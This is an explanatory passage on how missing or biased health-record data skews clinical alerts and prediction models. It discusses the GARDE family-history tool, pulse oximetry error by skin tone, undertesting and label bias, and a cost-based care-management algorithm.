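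When a rule uses NOT, missing data can trigger an alert instead of suppressing it. If an optician examined the patient's eyes but never told the hospital, the hospital's record shows no examination and the reminder still appears. People who get their care in several places may therefore miss alerts they need and trigger others they don't. A doctor can easily correct an unneeded reminder by asking the patient about it, but nothing prompts anyone to ask when a needed reminder is missing.

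Developers can instead treat missing information as a reason to look further. *Feasibility of an electronic patient-facing cancer family history tool* describes a questionnaire that leads to an offer of genetic testing and counselling for patients who are at moderate or high risk or who know little about their relatives' health.

### A tool that searches family histories

Family history is a good test of how missing data affects an alert, because a hospital usually learns about a patient's relatives only by asking. Family history also matters for treatment. *Comparing models of delivery for cancer genetics services* cites a study of women and men with newly diagnosed breast cancer and an inherited risk variant, 37% of whom had a family history that should have led to genetic testing before they fell ill.

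GARDE (Genetic Cancer Risk Detector) is software that searches health records for people without cancer whose family history suggests an inherited risk, so that the health system can offer them a genetic evaluation. *Incomplete Family History and Meeting Algorithmic Criteria for Genetic Evaluation* (Harris, Bather and colleagues, 2025) sets out GARDE's rules, which come from national guidelines. For example, a patient qualifies if a close relative had breast cancer before the age of 45, bowel cancer before 50, or ovarian or pancreatic cancer at any age. Close relatives include parents, siblings, children, grandparents, aunts and uncles.

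A woman whose sister had breast cancer at 41 meets the breast cancer criterion only if somebody has entered the relative, the type of cancer and the age at diagnosis in the right fields. If the entry gives no age, the software cannot confirm that the sister was under 45, and it leaves the woman out unless she meets another criterion. If there is no entry, her record looks the same as that of a woman with no cancer in her family.

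In *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues (2022) checked how often the necessary data existed in the records of 522,105 patients at University of Utah Health and NYU Langone Health in New York. The patients were aged 25 to 60 and had been seen in primary care within the previous three years. At Utah, 42.8% of white patients had a family history of cancer on file, compared with 17.3% of Black patients. The figures were 40.0% for English speakers and 18.4% for Spanish speakers. The racial gap was smaller at NYU (33.8% and 24.4%), but the language gap was about as wide in relative terms (31.1% and 15.1%).

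A blank family history of cancer can be accurate, because some patients have no relatives with cancer. Chavez-Yenter and colleagues therefore also counted patients with a family history of any disease on file. At Utah, 70.8% of white patients and 54.3% of Black patients had one. Differences in health are unlikely to explain that gap, because nearly every family has some illness to report. Among patients with some family history on file, about 60% of white patients and 32% of Black patients had an entry for cancer. The Black patients' histories may have been less complete, or their relatives may have had less cancer, but the records do not show which.

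The team could not determine why data were missing. They searched only the structured fields, so they would have overlooked a family history that a doctor typed into a note. Other research suggests some reasons. *Using the CFIR 2.0 Framework to Assess the Implementation of GARDE* (2026) notes that primary care doctors have too little time to collect family histories well. In *Barriers and facilitators of cancer genetic risk screening at community-based organizations*, staff at organisations serving Latinas in the United States described families that hide a cancer diagnosis, and relatives abroad who went to hospital only when they were dying.

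### Whom the tool selected

In a brief look at GARDE's output, Chavez-Yenter and colleagues also found that it selected 7,340 patients at Utah and 21,913 at NYU, about 5% and 6% of those it evaluated. At both sites the selected patients were more often white, non-Hispanic, female and English-speaking than the patients as a whole.

Three years later, Harris and colleagues examined the selections in more detail, but only among the 157,207 patients who had a family history of cancer on file. In this group, the racial gap largely disappeared. GARDE selected 10.0% of white patients and 10.6% of Black patients at Utah, and 10.3% and 10.0% at NYU.

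A group's overall selection rate is roughly the share of its patients with a cancer history on file multiplied by the share of those patients whom GARDE selected.

| Group | Cancer history on file, Utah | Selected, among those with a history, Utah | Selected, whole group, Utah (estimate) | Selected, whole group, NYU (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 42.8% | 10.0% | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| Black | 17.3% | 10.6% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
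| English-speaking | 40.0% | 10.1% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| Spanish-speaking | 18.4% | 8.2% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Women | 43.0% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| Men | 30.8% | 5.9% | 1.8% | 1.6% |

The two studies grouped race and language differently, and Harris and colleagues counted fewer selected patients overall, so the comparisons between groups are more reliable than the percentages. These comparisons suggest that GARDE selected Black patients at Utah less than half as often as white patients, and that nearly all of this gap arose because fewer Black patients had a cancer history on file. Spanish speakers at NYU were less likely than English speakers to have a history on file, and those who had one were less than half as likely to qualify.

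Harris and colleagues conclude, more reassuringly, that incomplete documentation was not associated with selection by sex, race or ethnicity. Their analysis offers little reassurance about missing family histories, because they excluded patients with no cancer history on file, who made up 61.3% of the Utah patients and 73.2% of those at NYU. They statistically estimated missing values for the patients' own age, sex, language and race, but not for their relatives' cancers.

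### What is measured and what is inferred

The gaps in the inputs and the make-up of the selected group were measured. But it is an inference that GARDE overlooked more eligible Black patients than white ones, because nobody interviewed the unselected patients to find out who qualified. If the same share of each group qualified, the tool would find eligible Black patients less than half as often as eligible white patients. The shares may differ, though. For instance, one of GARDE's criteria is Ashkenazi Jewish heritage combined with a family history of certain cancers, which would make more white patients eligible.

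The inference is stronger for men. Brothers and sisters have the same parents, grandparents, aunts and uncles, so men and women should meet criteria about their relatives at nearly the same rate. Yet the estimates suggest that GARDE selected women nearly three times as often as men at Utah. The more probable explanation is that clinicians ask women about family cancer more often, or that women know and report more. Women who worry about cancer in the family may be more likely to visit a primary care clinic, but that seems unlikely to explain a difference this large.

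*Screening Familial Risk for Hereditary Breast and Ovarian Cancer* (Kiser and Grzymski, 2024), a study in Nevada, found that a family history screen based on health records flagged only 39.9% of the people who screened positive in a survey. Patients flagged from their records were more likely to be white, older, female, privately insured and living in wealthier neighbourhoods. Kiser and Grzymski recommend asking patients directly, but they cite earlier work in which men and people on lower incomes knew less about their family history, so a questionnaire would close only part of the gap.

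GARDE adds an offer of care to the referrals that doctors already make, so a woman it fails to flag is no worse off than before the hospital installed it. The harm is that she misses a benefit others receive, and the gap between groups may widen even as the average patient does better. None of these studies followed patients long enough to count cancers that earlier testing might have prevented.

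Improving a selection rule does little for equality if the records it relies on stay the same. In *Enhanced family history-based algorithms increase the identification of individuals meeting criteria*, Bradshaw, Kawamoto and colleagues (2023) tested two changes on the records of 120,007 patients. Software that read free-text comments increased the number of people selected by 1.9%, and relaxed criteria that accepted partial matches increased it by 18.5%. The gains were similar in every group, so the relative differences persisted. For example, if a tool selects 4% of one group and 2% of another, raising both rates by a fifth gives 4.8% and 2.4%. The ratio stays the same, and the absolute gap grows from 2 to 2.4 percentage points.

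Free text can matter more than this where clinicians rely on it. In *Identifying Patients Who Meet Criteria for Genetic Testing of Hereditary Cancers*, a rule limited to structured fields found 29% of the eligible patients in a sample of 100, and adding free-text comments raised the share to 95%. However, all 100 patients already had a family history on file.

### When the measurement itself is wrong

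A number in a field can also be less accurate for some patients than for others, and checks for missing data won't detect this.

The best-known case is the pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a fingertip and estimates blood oxygen saturation from how much light gets through. Skin pigment absorbs some of the same light, and the devices tend to overestimate oxygen levels in people with darker skin. Doctors can check the reading against an arterial blood sample. If the sample shows a saturation below 88% while the oximeter shows more than 92%, the patient has occult hypoxaemia, or hidden low oxygen, and an alert based on the oximeter would not fire.

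*A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* summarises a study of 26,603 intensive care patients in which hidden low oxygen occurred in 3.6% of white patients, 6.2% of Black patients and 6.6% of Asian and American Indian patients. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* compared 9,023 pairs of readings from 1,061 children. Hidden low oxygen occurred in 5.8% of white children's readings and 9.6% of Black children's. After adjustment for age, sex, the oximeter reading and the use of drugs to support the circulation, the odds were 2.16 times as high for Black children (95% confidence interval 1.36 to 3.44).

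In the same study, the oximeters read an average of 3.5 points too high for white children and 4.3 points too high for Black children, a difference of less than one point. Individual errors varied widely in both groups, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose an alert fires when the reading falls below 94%, and a child's true saturation is 90%. If the errors follow a bell curve with those averages and that spread, the alert would fail for about 46% of white children and 52% of Black children. The small difference in average error would therefore cause additional missed alerts among Black children, although the alert would miss many children in both groups.

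Inconsistent readings also cause missed alerts, even if they are right on average. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* examined patients on general wards in American veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2019 and found a larger average error and less consistent readings in Black patients. The inconsistency makes the problem harder to correct at the bedside. When an oximeter had recently agreed with a blood sample, a later normal reading was fairly reassuring for a white patient but less so for a Black patient.

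During the COVID-19 pandemic, oxygen thresholds helped decide who counted as severely ill. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* describes earlier work by the same group in which overestimated readings made doctors slower to recognize that Black and Hispanic patients were eligible for treatment. That work used a statistical model to predict some patients' true oxygen levels, so it is weaker evidence than paired measurements. But paired measurements are subject to informative presence too, because they exist only for patients whose doctors ordered an arterial sample, usually out of worry. Nobody knows how common hidden low oxygen is among patients who never had the test.

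The same error can change a diagnosis. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) reports a Mass General Brigham study of sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops or becomes shallow during the night. Sleep laboratories often count a breathing event only if the oximeter shows a large enough fall in oxygen. Of the events that airflow sensors detected, researchers using this method counted about 20% fewer in Black participants than in white participants. Doctors usually classify sleep apnoea as moderate from 15 events an hour. If a white patient scored 16, a Black patient with the same breathing might score about 13 and be diagnosed with mild disease. Some of the difference could be physiological, since body weight and lung function affect how far oxygen falls during an event.

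Regulators have responded slowly. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale in the United States, recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. Sleep Review reports that an analysis led by Johns Hopkins researchers found that only 25% of FDA clearance summaries since 2016 contained any term relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. Manufacturers may have run tests that the summaries omit, but a hospital comparing devices would not know about them.

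The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, a draft issued in January 2025, proposes more detailed testing and labelling. In April 2026 the agency's website still marked it as a draft, "not for implementation", and even a final version would be non-binding. The FDA expects some existing oximeters to meet the proposed criteria without major changes and plans to review their new labels within 30 days. The proposal excludes oximeters sold for general wellness or sport (Healthcare IT News, *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*). Michael Lipnick and other researchers quoted in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* welcomed the draft as a great step forward but warned that, without refinement, it could have unintended harmful effects.

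Manufacturers have begun to advertise accuracy across skin tones. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports a typical error of 1.6% for a new Philips sensor, measured across diverse skin tones. This figure is a root mean square, so it gives the size of the errors but not their direction. If a sensor always read 1.6 points too high for one group and 1.6 points too low for another, it would have the same score in both, but an alert with a fixed threshold would trigger at a different true oxygen level in each. A hospital choosing a sensor should therefore ask for the average signed error in each group.

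### When a standard rule removes a difference

Without a rule, doctors decide case by case, and their decisions can differ between groups too. The strongest fairness argument for decision support is that it applies the same criteria to every patient.

Hospital patients are at risk of blood clots in the veins, and doctors can prevent many of these with blood-thinning drugs or other measures. Lau, Haider and colleagues (2015), in *Eliminating health care disparities with mandatory clinical decision support*, studied a computer tool that Johns Hopkins required doctors to use when choosing preventive treatment. The doctor completed a checklist of the patient's risk factors for clots and any reasons to avoid blood-thinning drugs, and the software then recommended a suitable treatment. The researchers used past records from two clinical services to compare prescribing by patients' race and sex.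 Prescribing had varied widely before the hospital introduced the tool. Afterwards, the racial differences in preventive treatment disappeared on both services.

The result is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as staff training or greater attention to clots across the hospital. The result also concerns only prescriptions. Patients can still miss doses, and equal prescribing would not guarantee equal rates of clots. Part of the effect may be arithmetical. Once a hospital treats at least 95% of eligible patients in every group, no gap between groups can exceed five percentage points, whatever caused the original difference.

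The design of the Johns Hopkins tool explains much of why it could succeed where GARDE has difficulty. GARDE searches for data from earlier visits that may never have been entered. The Johns Hopkins tool required doctors to enter the data when they made the decision, so an unanswered question held up the process instead of being counted as a "no". It also covered people already in hospital, which removed the problem of reaching care.

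Doctors need time to complete mandatory checklists, so a hospital could not reasonably require one for every disease. A checklist also depends on accurate answers. If a doctor ticks "no previous clot" because an earlier hospital's records never arrived, or because the consultation took place without an interpreter, the software will calculate the wrong risk even though the form is complete.

### Skewed enrolment and biased output

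Doctors also use many published scores and rules that they work through by hand or online, such as those for deciding who needs a head scan after an injury. In *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, Obra, Singh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 690 of these instruments from MDCalc, a popular medical website. They examined who took part in the original studies, what information each instrument used and how its developers defined the outcome.

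Of the participants, 73% were white and 55% were male. Compared with the American population in 2020, white people were over-represented and Latino people were under-represented. Among the 374 instruments with usable data on sex, 65% came from studies with more men than women. Thirteen of the 690 instruments used race or ethnicity as an input.

These figures are often the first evidence people cite for bias in medical algorithms, but Obra and colleagues call them signs of *potential* bias. They call an instrument biased only once someone has shown that it performs worse for a particular group. A rule developed mostly in white men will work equally well for Black women if the signs it uses relate to the disease in the same way in both groups. The dementia definitions that Banda and colleagues trained at Stanford performed about equally well across racial groups, although the patients were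 mostly white.

A skew that is appropriate in one region can also be misleading in another. The Kruis score, which helps to diagnose irritable bowel syndrome, came from a study with more women than men. This fits Western countries, where the syndrome is more common in women, but in Asia it is about equally common in both sexes.

Skewed enrolment does reliably create uncertainty about how well an instrument works in under-represented groups. The median instrument in the review came from a study of 853 people. If 73% of them were white, about 230 were not, and if one person in ten had the outcome, there were about 23 cases among all the other racial groups combined, too few to measure sensitivity in any one of them. An instrument could therefore pass its original validation whether it worked well for both Black and white patients or missed Black patients twice as often as white ones.

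Balanced enrolment would not guarantee a fair instrument either, because a study could still lose more of the outcomes in one group than in another. Obra and colleagues found that 177 of the 690 instruments depended on following patients over time to establish the outcome, and 70 of these required at least some contact by telephone or in person. The Canadian CT Head Rule, for example, left out patients the investigators could not reach. People without a stable address or telephone are harder to reach, so their outcomes are more likely to be missing.

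## When a definition supplies the answers a model learns from

A model trained on health records usually learns which patients fell ill from a phenotype definition. If the definition misses someone who was ill, the training data will show that person as having stayed healthy, and the model will learn to assign a lower risk to similar patients.

### From definition to training label

Suppose a hospital wants to predict who will develop type 2 diabetes within a year. Its developers choose a starting date and exclude patients who already meet the definition. They take the model's inputs from records before that date. Then they apply the definition to the following year's records, labeling every patient it selects 1 and everyone else 0. The software adjusts the model until its predictions match these training labels as closely as possible.

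The zeros include people who stayed healthy and people who developed diabetes without meeting the definition, and the software cannot tell them apart. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that many researchers give untested patients a negative label. This is common in models of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because many sepsis definitions require laboratory results that an untested patient cannot have. Researchers label untested patients this way because a model trained only on tested patients, who are often a small minority, might work only for people like them.

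### Why more data does not help

Label bias is a difference between groups in how well the training label matches the outcome it stands for. People often confuse it with having too few patients from a group, but more data affects the two problems differently.

Suppose a group of patients has a true risk of 30%. If the labels are accurate, the model's estimate of that risk will usually fall between 21% and 39% with data from 100 patients, and between 29% and 31% with data from 10,000. If the labels capture only 60% of the cases, those ranges become 10% to 26% and 17% to 19%. The extra data make the estimate more precise, but it centers on 18%, which is 12 points too low.

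A hospital concerned about how well its model works for a small group can therefore improve it by adding patients from that group, provided that their illnesses are recorded as often as other patients' are. If their illnesses are recorded less often, adding these patients will only add more wrong labels.

### How a 30% risk becomes 24% or 18%

In the simplest case, a model trained on incomplete labels predicts:

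predicted risk = true risk × share of cases that the labels capture

Suppose 1,000 patients in each of two groups have a true risk of 30%, and the hospital's software alerts a doctor when the predicted risk is 20% or more.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients who fall ill | 300 | 300 |
| Share of cases that the labels capture | 80% | 60% |
| Patients labelled as ill | 240 | 180 |
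| Risk that the model predicts | 24% | 18% |
| Alert at 20% or more | Yes | No |

Every patient in group A triggers an alert and no patient in group B does, although both groups are equally likely to fall ill. A patient in group A needs a true risk of 25% (20 ÷ 0.8) to reach the threshold, while a patient in group B needs 33% (20 ÷ 0.6).

This calculation assumes, among other things, that the definition never labels a healthy person as ill. If it labelled 5% of the healthy people in each group as ill, the predictions would rise to 27.5% and 21.5%, and both groups would trigger alerts. The six-point gap would remain, so a threshold of 25% would separate the groups again.

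The calculation also assumes that, within each group, a case's chance of being missed is unrelated to the model's inputs, which is often untrue in practice. If half of group B have a regular doctor, and the labels capture 90% of their cases but only 30% of the other half's, the average is still 60%. But a model whose inputs show who has a regular doctor will predict 27% for the first half and 9% for the second. The alert would then work for people in group B with good access to care and fail badly for the rest.

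Finally, the inputs must reveal a patient's group, either directly or through details such as insurance and address, from which a model can often infer race. If they don't, the model will predict the average of 21% for everyone, and both groups will trigger alerts. Group B would then benefit from group A's better labels.

### Why the usual checks miss it

Before using a model, developers normally check its calibration on patients who were not in the training data. Here the model would predict 240 cases in group A and 180 in group B, the same numbers as the labels show. The calibration looks perfect in both groups because the test labels are incomplete in the same way as the training labels. Compared with the number of patients who really fell ill, the model would predict 60 cases too few in group A and 120 too few in group B.

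Comparing the AUC of each group can also miss the problem, even if researchers know who is really ill. Suppose the model multiplies everyone's true risk by 0.8 in group A and by 0.6 in group B. The order of patients within each group stays the same, so each group's AUC does not change. The ranking is wrong only between patients from different groups. A patient in group B with a true risk of 35% gets a prediction of 21%, while one in group A with a true risk of 28% gets 22.4%. A clinic that gives its last appointment to the patient with the higher prediction would choose the one with the lower true risk.

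### Disparate censorship and undertesting

Missing tests are one source of label bias, and Chang, Sjoding and Wiens worked out when they should harm a model. They call a difference in testing rates between groups disparate censorship, because it hides the true outcome more often in one group:

P(tested | group A) ≠ P(tested | group B)

Different testing rates can be appropriate if one group is sicker. Undertesting is a difference between people at the same level of risk. Group B is undertested if, over some range of risk r:

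P(tested | risk r, group B) < P(tested | risk r, group A)

Equal overall testing rates can hide undertesting. Suppose 20% of group A and 40% of group B are at high risk, and doctors test 10% of the low-risk patients in both groups. If they test 80% of the high-risk patients in group A and 45% of those in group B, they test 24% of each group, even though high-risk patients in group B are much less likely to be tested.

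Less testing in one group makes labels wrong only when doctors miss cases as a result. If they order fewer unnecessary tests for healthy people in that group, those people are still correctly labeled negative.

In their theoretical analysis, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens assume that tests are perfectly accurate and that a patient's label is positive only if the patient has the condition and is tested for it. They ask whether a model trained on such labels will rank patients equally well in both groups. They measure this with the AUC within each group and a cross-group AUC, the probability that an ill patient from one group scores higher than a healthy patient from the other. A model has no cross-group gap if this probability is the same whichever group the ill patient comes from.

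| How the groups differ | No gap in ranking | Possible gap in ranking |
|---|---|---|
| They have the same inputs, and the same inputs mean the same risk | Always, even with undertesting | Never |
| Their inputs differ, but the same inputs mean the same risk | Doctors undertest the lower-risk group, or miss no cases | Doctors undertest the higher-risk group and miss cases |
| They have the same inputs, but the same inputs mean different risks | Doctors weigh the signs of illness correctly for each group, even if they demand stronger signs in one | Doctors rely on signs that suit one group better than the other |

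When the groups don't differ at all, the model cannot treat them differently, whatever the labels contain, as in the case above where it predicted 21% for everyone. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens consider identical groups unlikely in practice, since health and access to care usually vary between groups.

The second row is less intuitive. Suppose doctors test everyone in a low-risk group but only the most obvious cases in a high-risk group. Just above the point where the disease begins, patients with higher scores are more likely to belong to the high-risk group, so their disease is more likely to be missed and labeled negative. Over that range, sicker patients are less likely to have a positive label, and the model learns to rank them as healthier. If doctors undertest the low-risk group instead, missed cases become rarer as the score rises, and the model still learns the correct order.

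Heart attacks illustrate the third row because typical symptoms differ between men and women. If doctors looked for the right symptoms in women but tested only the most severe cases, the labels would miss milder cases but still rank women correctly. If doctors instead decided whom to test by looking for symptoms typical of men, they would miss some of the women at highest risk.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Doctors must decide whom to test by applying a cut-off to each patient's risk, apart from a few random tests, and the inputs must separate the ill from the healthy perfectly, though no real disease is that predictable. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens say it is unclear how far their assumptions hold in practice. "No gap" also means only that the model ranks patients equally well. The predicted risks may still be wrong, and doctors may still be missing cases.

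### What the simulations found

To see how large the gaps could be, the same researchers created artificial patients with ten characteristics each. They trained models on 2,000 patients, tested them on 20,000, and repeated every experiment 100 times. Because the patients were artificial, the researchers knew which ones were ill and could check the models' predictions against that.

When doctors tested everyone who was ill, the AUC was 0.983 in the low-risk group and 0.990 in the high-risk group. These fell to 0.850 and 0.900 when doctors severely undertested the high-risk group. The AUC gap between the groups grew from 0.007 to 0.050, and the gap in cross-group ranking grew from 0.039 to 0.166.

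The AUC fell further in the low-risk group, although every label in that group was correct. A single model served both groups, so the wrong labels from one group worsened its predictions for the other. A lower AUC in one group therefore does not necessarily mean that doctors are undertesting that group.

Undertesting the low-risk group did little harm to the model's performance. Even when doctors missed nearly all of that group's cases, the AUC gap was at most 0.01 and the cross-group gap was between 0.04 and 0.06. The model had learned what the disease looked like from the other group. This is encouraging because such a model could find people whom doctors overlook. It also means that a small gap in a model's performance can occur alongside a very large gap in diagnosis.

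In the other main experiment, the signs of illness differed between the groups. With the largest difference in the paper's featured version, the AUC gap was 0.134 when doctors missed nobody and 0.266 under the most severe undertesting. About half of the final gap therefore came from the difficulty of learning two patterns of disease at once. Severe undertesting also produced a gap of 0.143 when both groups had the same signs of illness, although the theory predicts no gap in that case. The theory describes what happens with unlimited data, and 2,000 patients were evidently too few.

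### The feedback loop

A model trained on undertested patients can lead to more undertesting. When doctors test a group less, the labels miss more of its cases, so the model predicts lower risks for it. Doctors who follow those predictions then order fewer tests for the group, and the next version of the model is trained on the resulting records.

The gap can widen even if testing in group B doesn't fall. In the example above, suppose the alerts lead doctors to test more people in group A, so that the labels capture 90% of its cases instead of 80%. Group B triggers no alerts, so the labels still capture 60% of its cases. The retrained model will predict 27% for group A and 18% for group B, and the gap will have grown from six percentage points to nine.

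Chang, Sjoding and Wiens describe this loop but do not simulate it. Its strength in a real hospital depends on how closely doctors follow the model, and the loop weakens when they order tests on their own judgment. Researchers have proposed training methods that account for the missing labels, such as the one in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024).

### How much testing differs in real hospitals

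MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, is one of the datasets that researchers use most often to train medical models. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens compared how often nine common tests were done across 337,630 hospital admissions of white patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Seven of the tests were significantly less common in Black patients' admissions. For example, 71.3% of white patients' admissions and 63.7% of Black patients' admissions included a basic metabolic panel, a set of blood tests that covers kidney function and blood sugar. For blood cultures, which detect infection in the blood, the figures were 15.2% and 13.0%.

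This is disparate censorship, but it does not prove undertesting, because the comparison did not account for how ill the patients were. A later study by some of the same researchers, *Racial differences in laboratory testing* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024), came closer to proving it. They examined emergency department visits at the Boston hospital and at Michigan Medicine in Ann Arbor, and paired each Black patient's visit with a white patient's visit that matched it on age, sex, main complaint and triage score, a nurse's rating of how urgently the patient needs care.

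| Test | White rate minus Black rate, Boston | White rate minus Black rate, Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | +1.7 points | +2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | +1.5 points | +1.9 points |
| Blood culture | +0.9 points | +0.7 points |
| Troponin | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

Matching removed most of the difference. Before matching, the gap for complete blood counts in Boston was 9.1 points. White patients were also older and, according to triage scores, slightly sicker. The gap in troponin tests, which detect heart damage, reversed after matching, with Black patients more likely to be tested. A heart attack label that depends on troponin could therefore miss more white patients than Black patients, at least among people with similar complaints.

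The remaining gaps are small compared with those in the example. After matching, 10.3% of white patients and 9.5% of Black patients in Boston had a blood culture. If the labels captured 80% of serious infections in white patients, and the missing cultures were as likely to be positive as the others, the labels would capture about 74% in Black patients. A true risk of 30% would then appear as 24% for white patients and 22% for Black patients, and both would still trigger the alert. The real effect is probably smaller, because doctors tend to skip the tests they think least likely to find anything.

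Matching can also hide a difference. If nurses underestimate how ill Black patients are, pairing patients by triage score compares sicker Black patients with healthier white ones. The results were similar without the triage score, which makes this less of a worry. But the matched group included only about half of Black patients' visits in Boston, and the data included only people who reached an emergency department. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues add that nobody can measure the resulting gap in a model's performance without knowing the true diagnoses.

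Characteristics other than race could also matter. *Potential source of bias in AI models* (Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about sex and language in the testing of lactate, a blood marker that doctors use to assess sepsis.

### Predicting cost instead of need

A training label can also record the wrong outcome for everyone. The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that large American health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing help and appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

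In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital. They also had its inputs, the outcome it predicted and data on the patients' later health, which outside researchers rarely see for a commercial product. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were in the top 3%. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

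At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

The cause was the training label. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year, and the hospital treated that prediction as a measure of need. Sicker people usually cost more, but Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that some faced other barriers, such as transport or work, and that distrust and doctors' attitudes also reduced the care that Black patients received.

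Comparing average costs would have hidden the problem. Black patients' care cost more overall, averaging $8,442 a year compared with $7,540 for white patients, because Black patients were considerably sicker. The algorithm's cost predictions also appeared well calibrated. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, it underestimated Black patients' needs.

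To estimate how many people this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real algorithm could be expected to achieve this, because the simulation used health conditions that are known only afterwards.

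A more realistic test was to train new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. None of the models used race as an input.

| Training label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
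| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, but the group accounted for a smaller share of total spending. A hospital could therefore defend the cost label only if its programme aimed to find expensive patients rather than help the sickest.

Doctors reviewed the records of only those patients the algorithm had selected, and they corrected little of its bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

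The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with no change to the inputs or the training method.

Changing the label worked because the hospital already had a better measure of need. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens note that this solution is harder to apply when tests are missing. A positive blood culture is the right outcome for a model of bloodstream infection, but the hospital has no culture results for patients who weren't tested.

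### A count of conditions is also a set of definitions

The improved label also has a weakness, which is that it misses undiagnosed conditions such as kidney disease. Researchers count a patient's chronic conditions by running a phenotype definition for each one, and these definitions relied on diagnosis codes.

If doctors diagnose a smaller share of Black patients' conditions than of white patients', the study understates the original bias. For example, if the records contain 90% of white patients' conditions and 80% of Black patients', the averages of 3.8 and 4.8 at the cut-off would correspond to true averages of 4.2 and 6.0. Black patients would then have 42% more conditions than white patients with the same score, instead of 26%. A model trained to predict the recorded count would still select too few Black patients, although it would probably do much better than one trained on cost.

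Obermeyer and colleagues did not test this, and the direction of the error isn't certain. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year compared with 4.94), which would give doctors fewer chances to diagnose them. But they had more emergency visits and hospital stays, where doctors also record diagnoses. Haemoglobin A1c and blood pressure measurements provide a partial check, because they don't depend on anyone choosing a code, although they exclude people who weren't measured. These measurements also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients at the same score.

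### A label from the scales

A study of childhood obesity in Philadelphia shows how a model can perform when its label comes from a measurement. Campbell, Bose and Masino (2024), in *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, trained four types of model to distinguish children who had just become obese from children with a healthy weight. They used the records of 9,554 patients, half of whom were obese. The inputs were age, sex, race, type of insurance and 70 patterns of diagnoses, such as asthma at the previous visit.

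The models did slightly better for groups that usually have worse access to care. One of the two best-performing models had an AUC of 0.79 for Black children and 0.76 for white children. Its AUC was 0.80 for children enrolled in Medicaid or a similar public programme and 0.76 for the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the most useful diagnoses were more common among Black children. Asthma was the best predictor in three of the four models, and 49% of the children with an earlier asthma diagnosis were Black, compared with 25% of all children in the study.

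This is good evidence against assuming that a model trained on health records will always do worse for disadvantaged groups, but it does not test what happens when labels are missing more often in one group. The researchers defined obesity by body mass index, calculated from height and weight, so a child whose index was high enough counted as obese even if no doctor had entered a code for it. If they had used obesity codes, and doctors had coded obesity less often in one group, the models could have learned that difference.

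Even this label required weighing and measuring the child. The study needed suitable measurements from two visits for both children in each matched pair, and only 4,843 of the 49,694 original pairs had them. Children who rarely saw a doctor were probably among those left out. The AUC measures only how well the models ranked children within each group, so equal AUCs would not guarantee that a fixed threshold treated the groups equally.

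### Models that predict the next code

Some newer models learn to predict the entries in a patient's record rather than a single outcome. Their developers list each patient's entries in date order, such as a clinic visit, a blood test, an E11 code and a metformin prescription. They train the model to predict the next entry from the earlier ones, as a language model predicts the next word. The trained model can estimate the chance of almost any coded disease, or generate a possible future for the patient one entry at a time.

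The developers don't have to write a phenotype definition for each disease, but the training labels are still there. Each next entry in the record is a label, and an illness that nobody coded never appears as one. If misses are unrelated to the earlier entries within each group, the model will learn:

P(the code appears) = P(the patient falls ill) × P(someone records the code, if the patient is ill)

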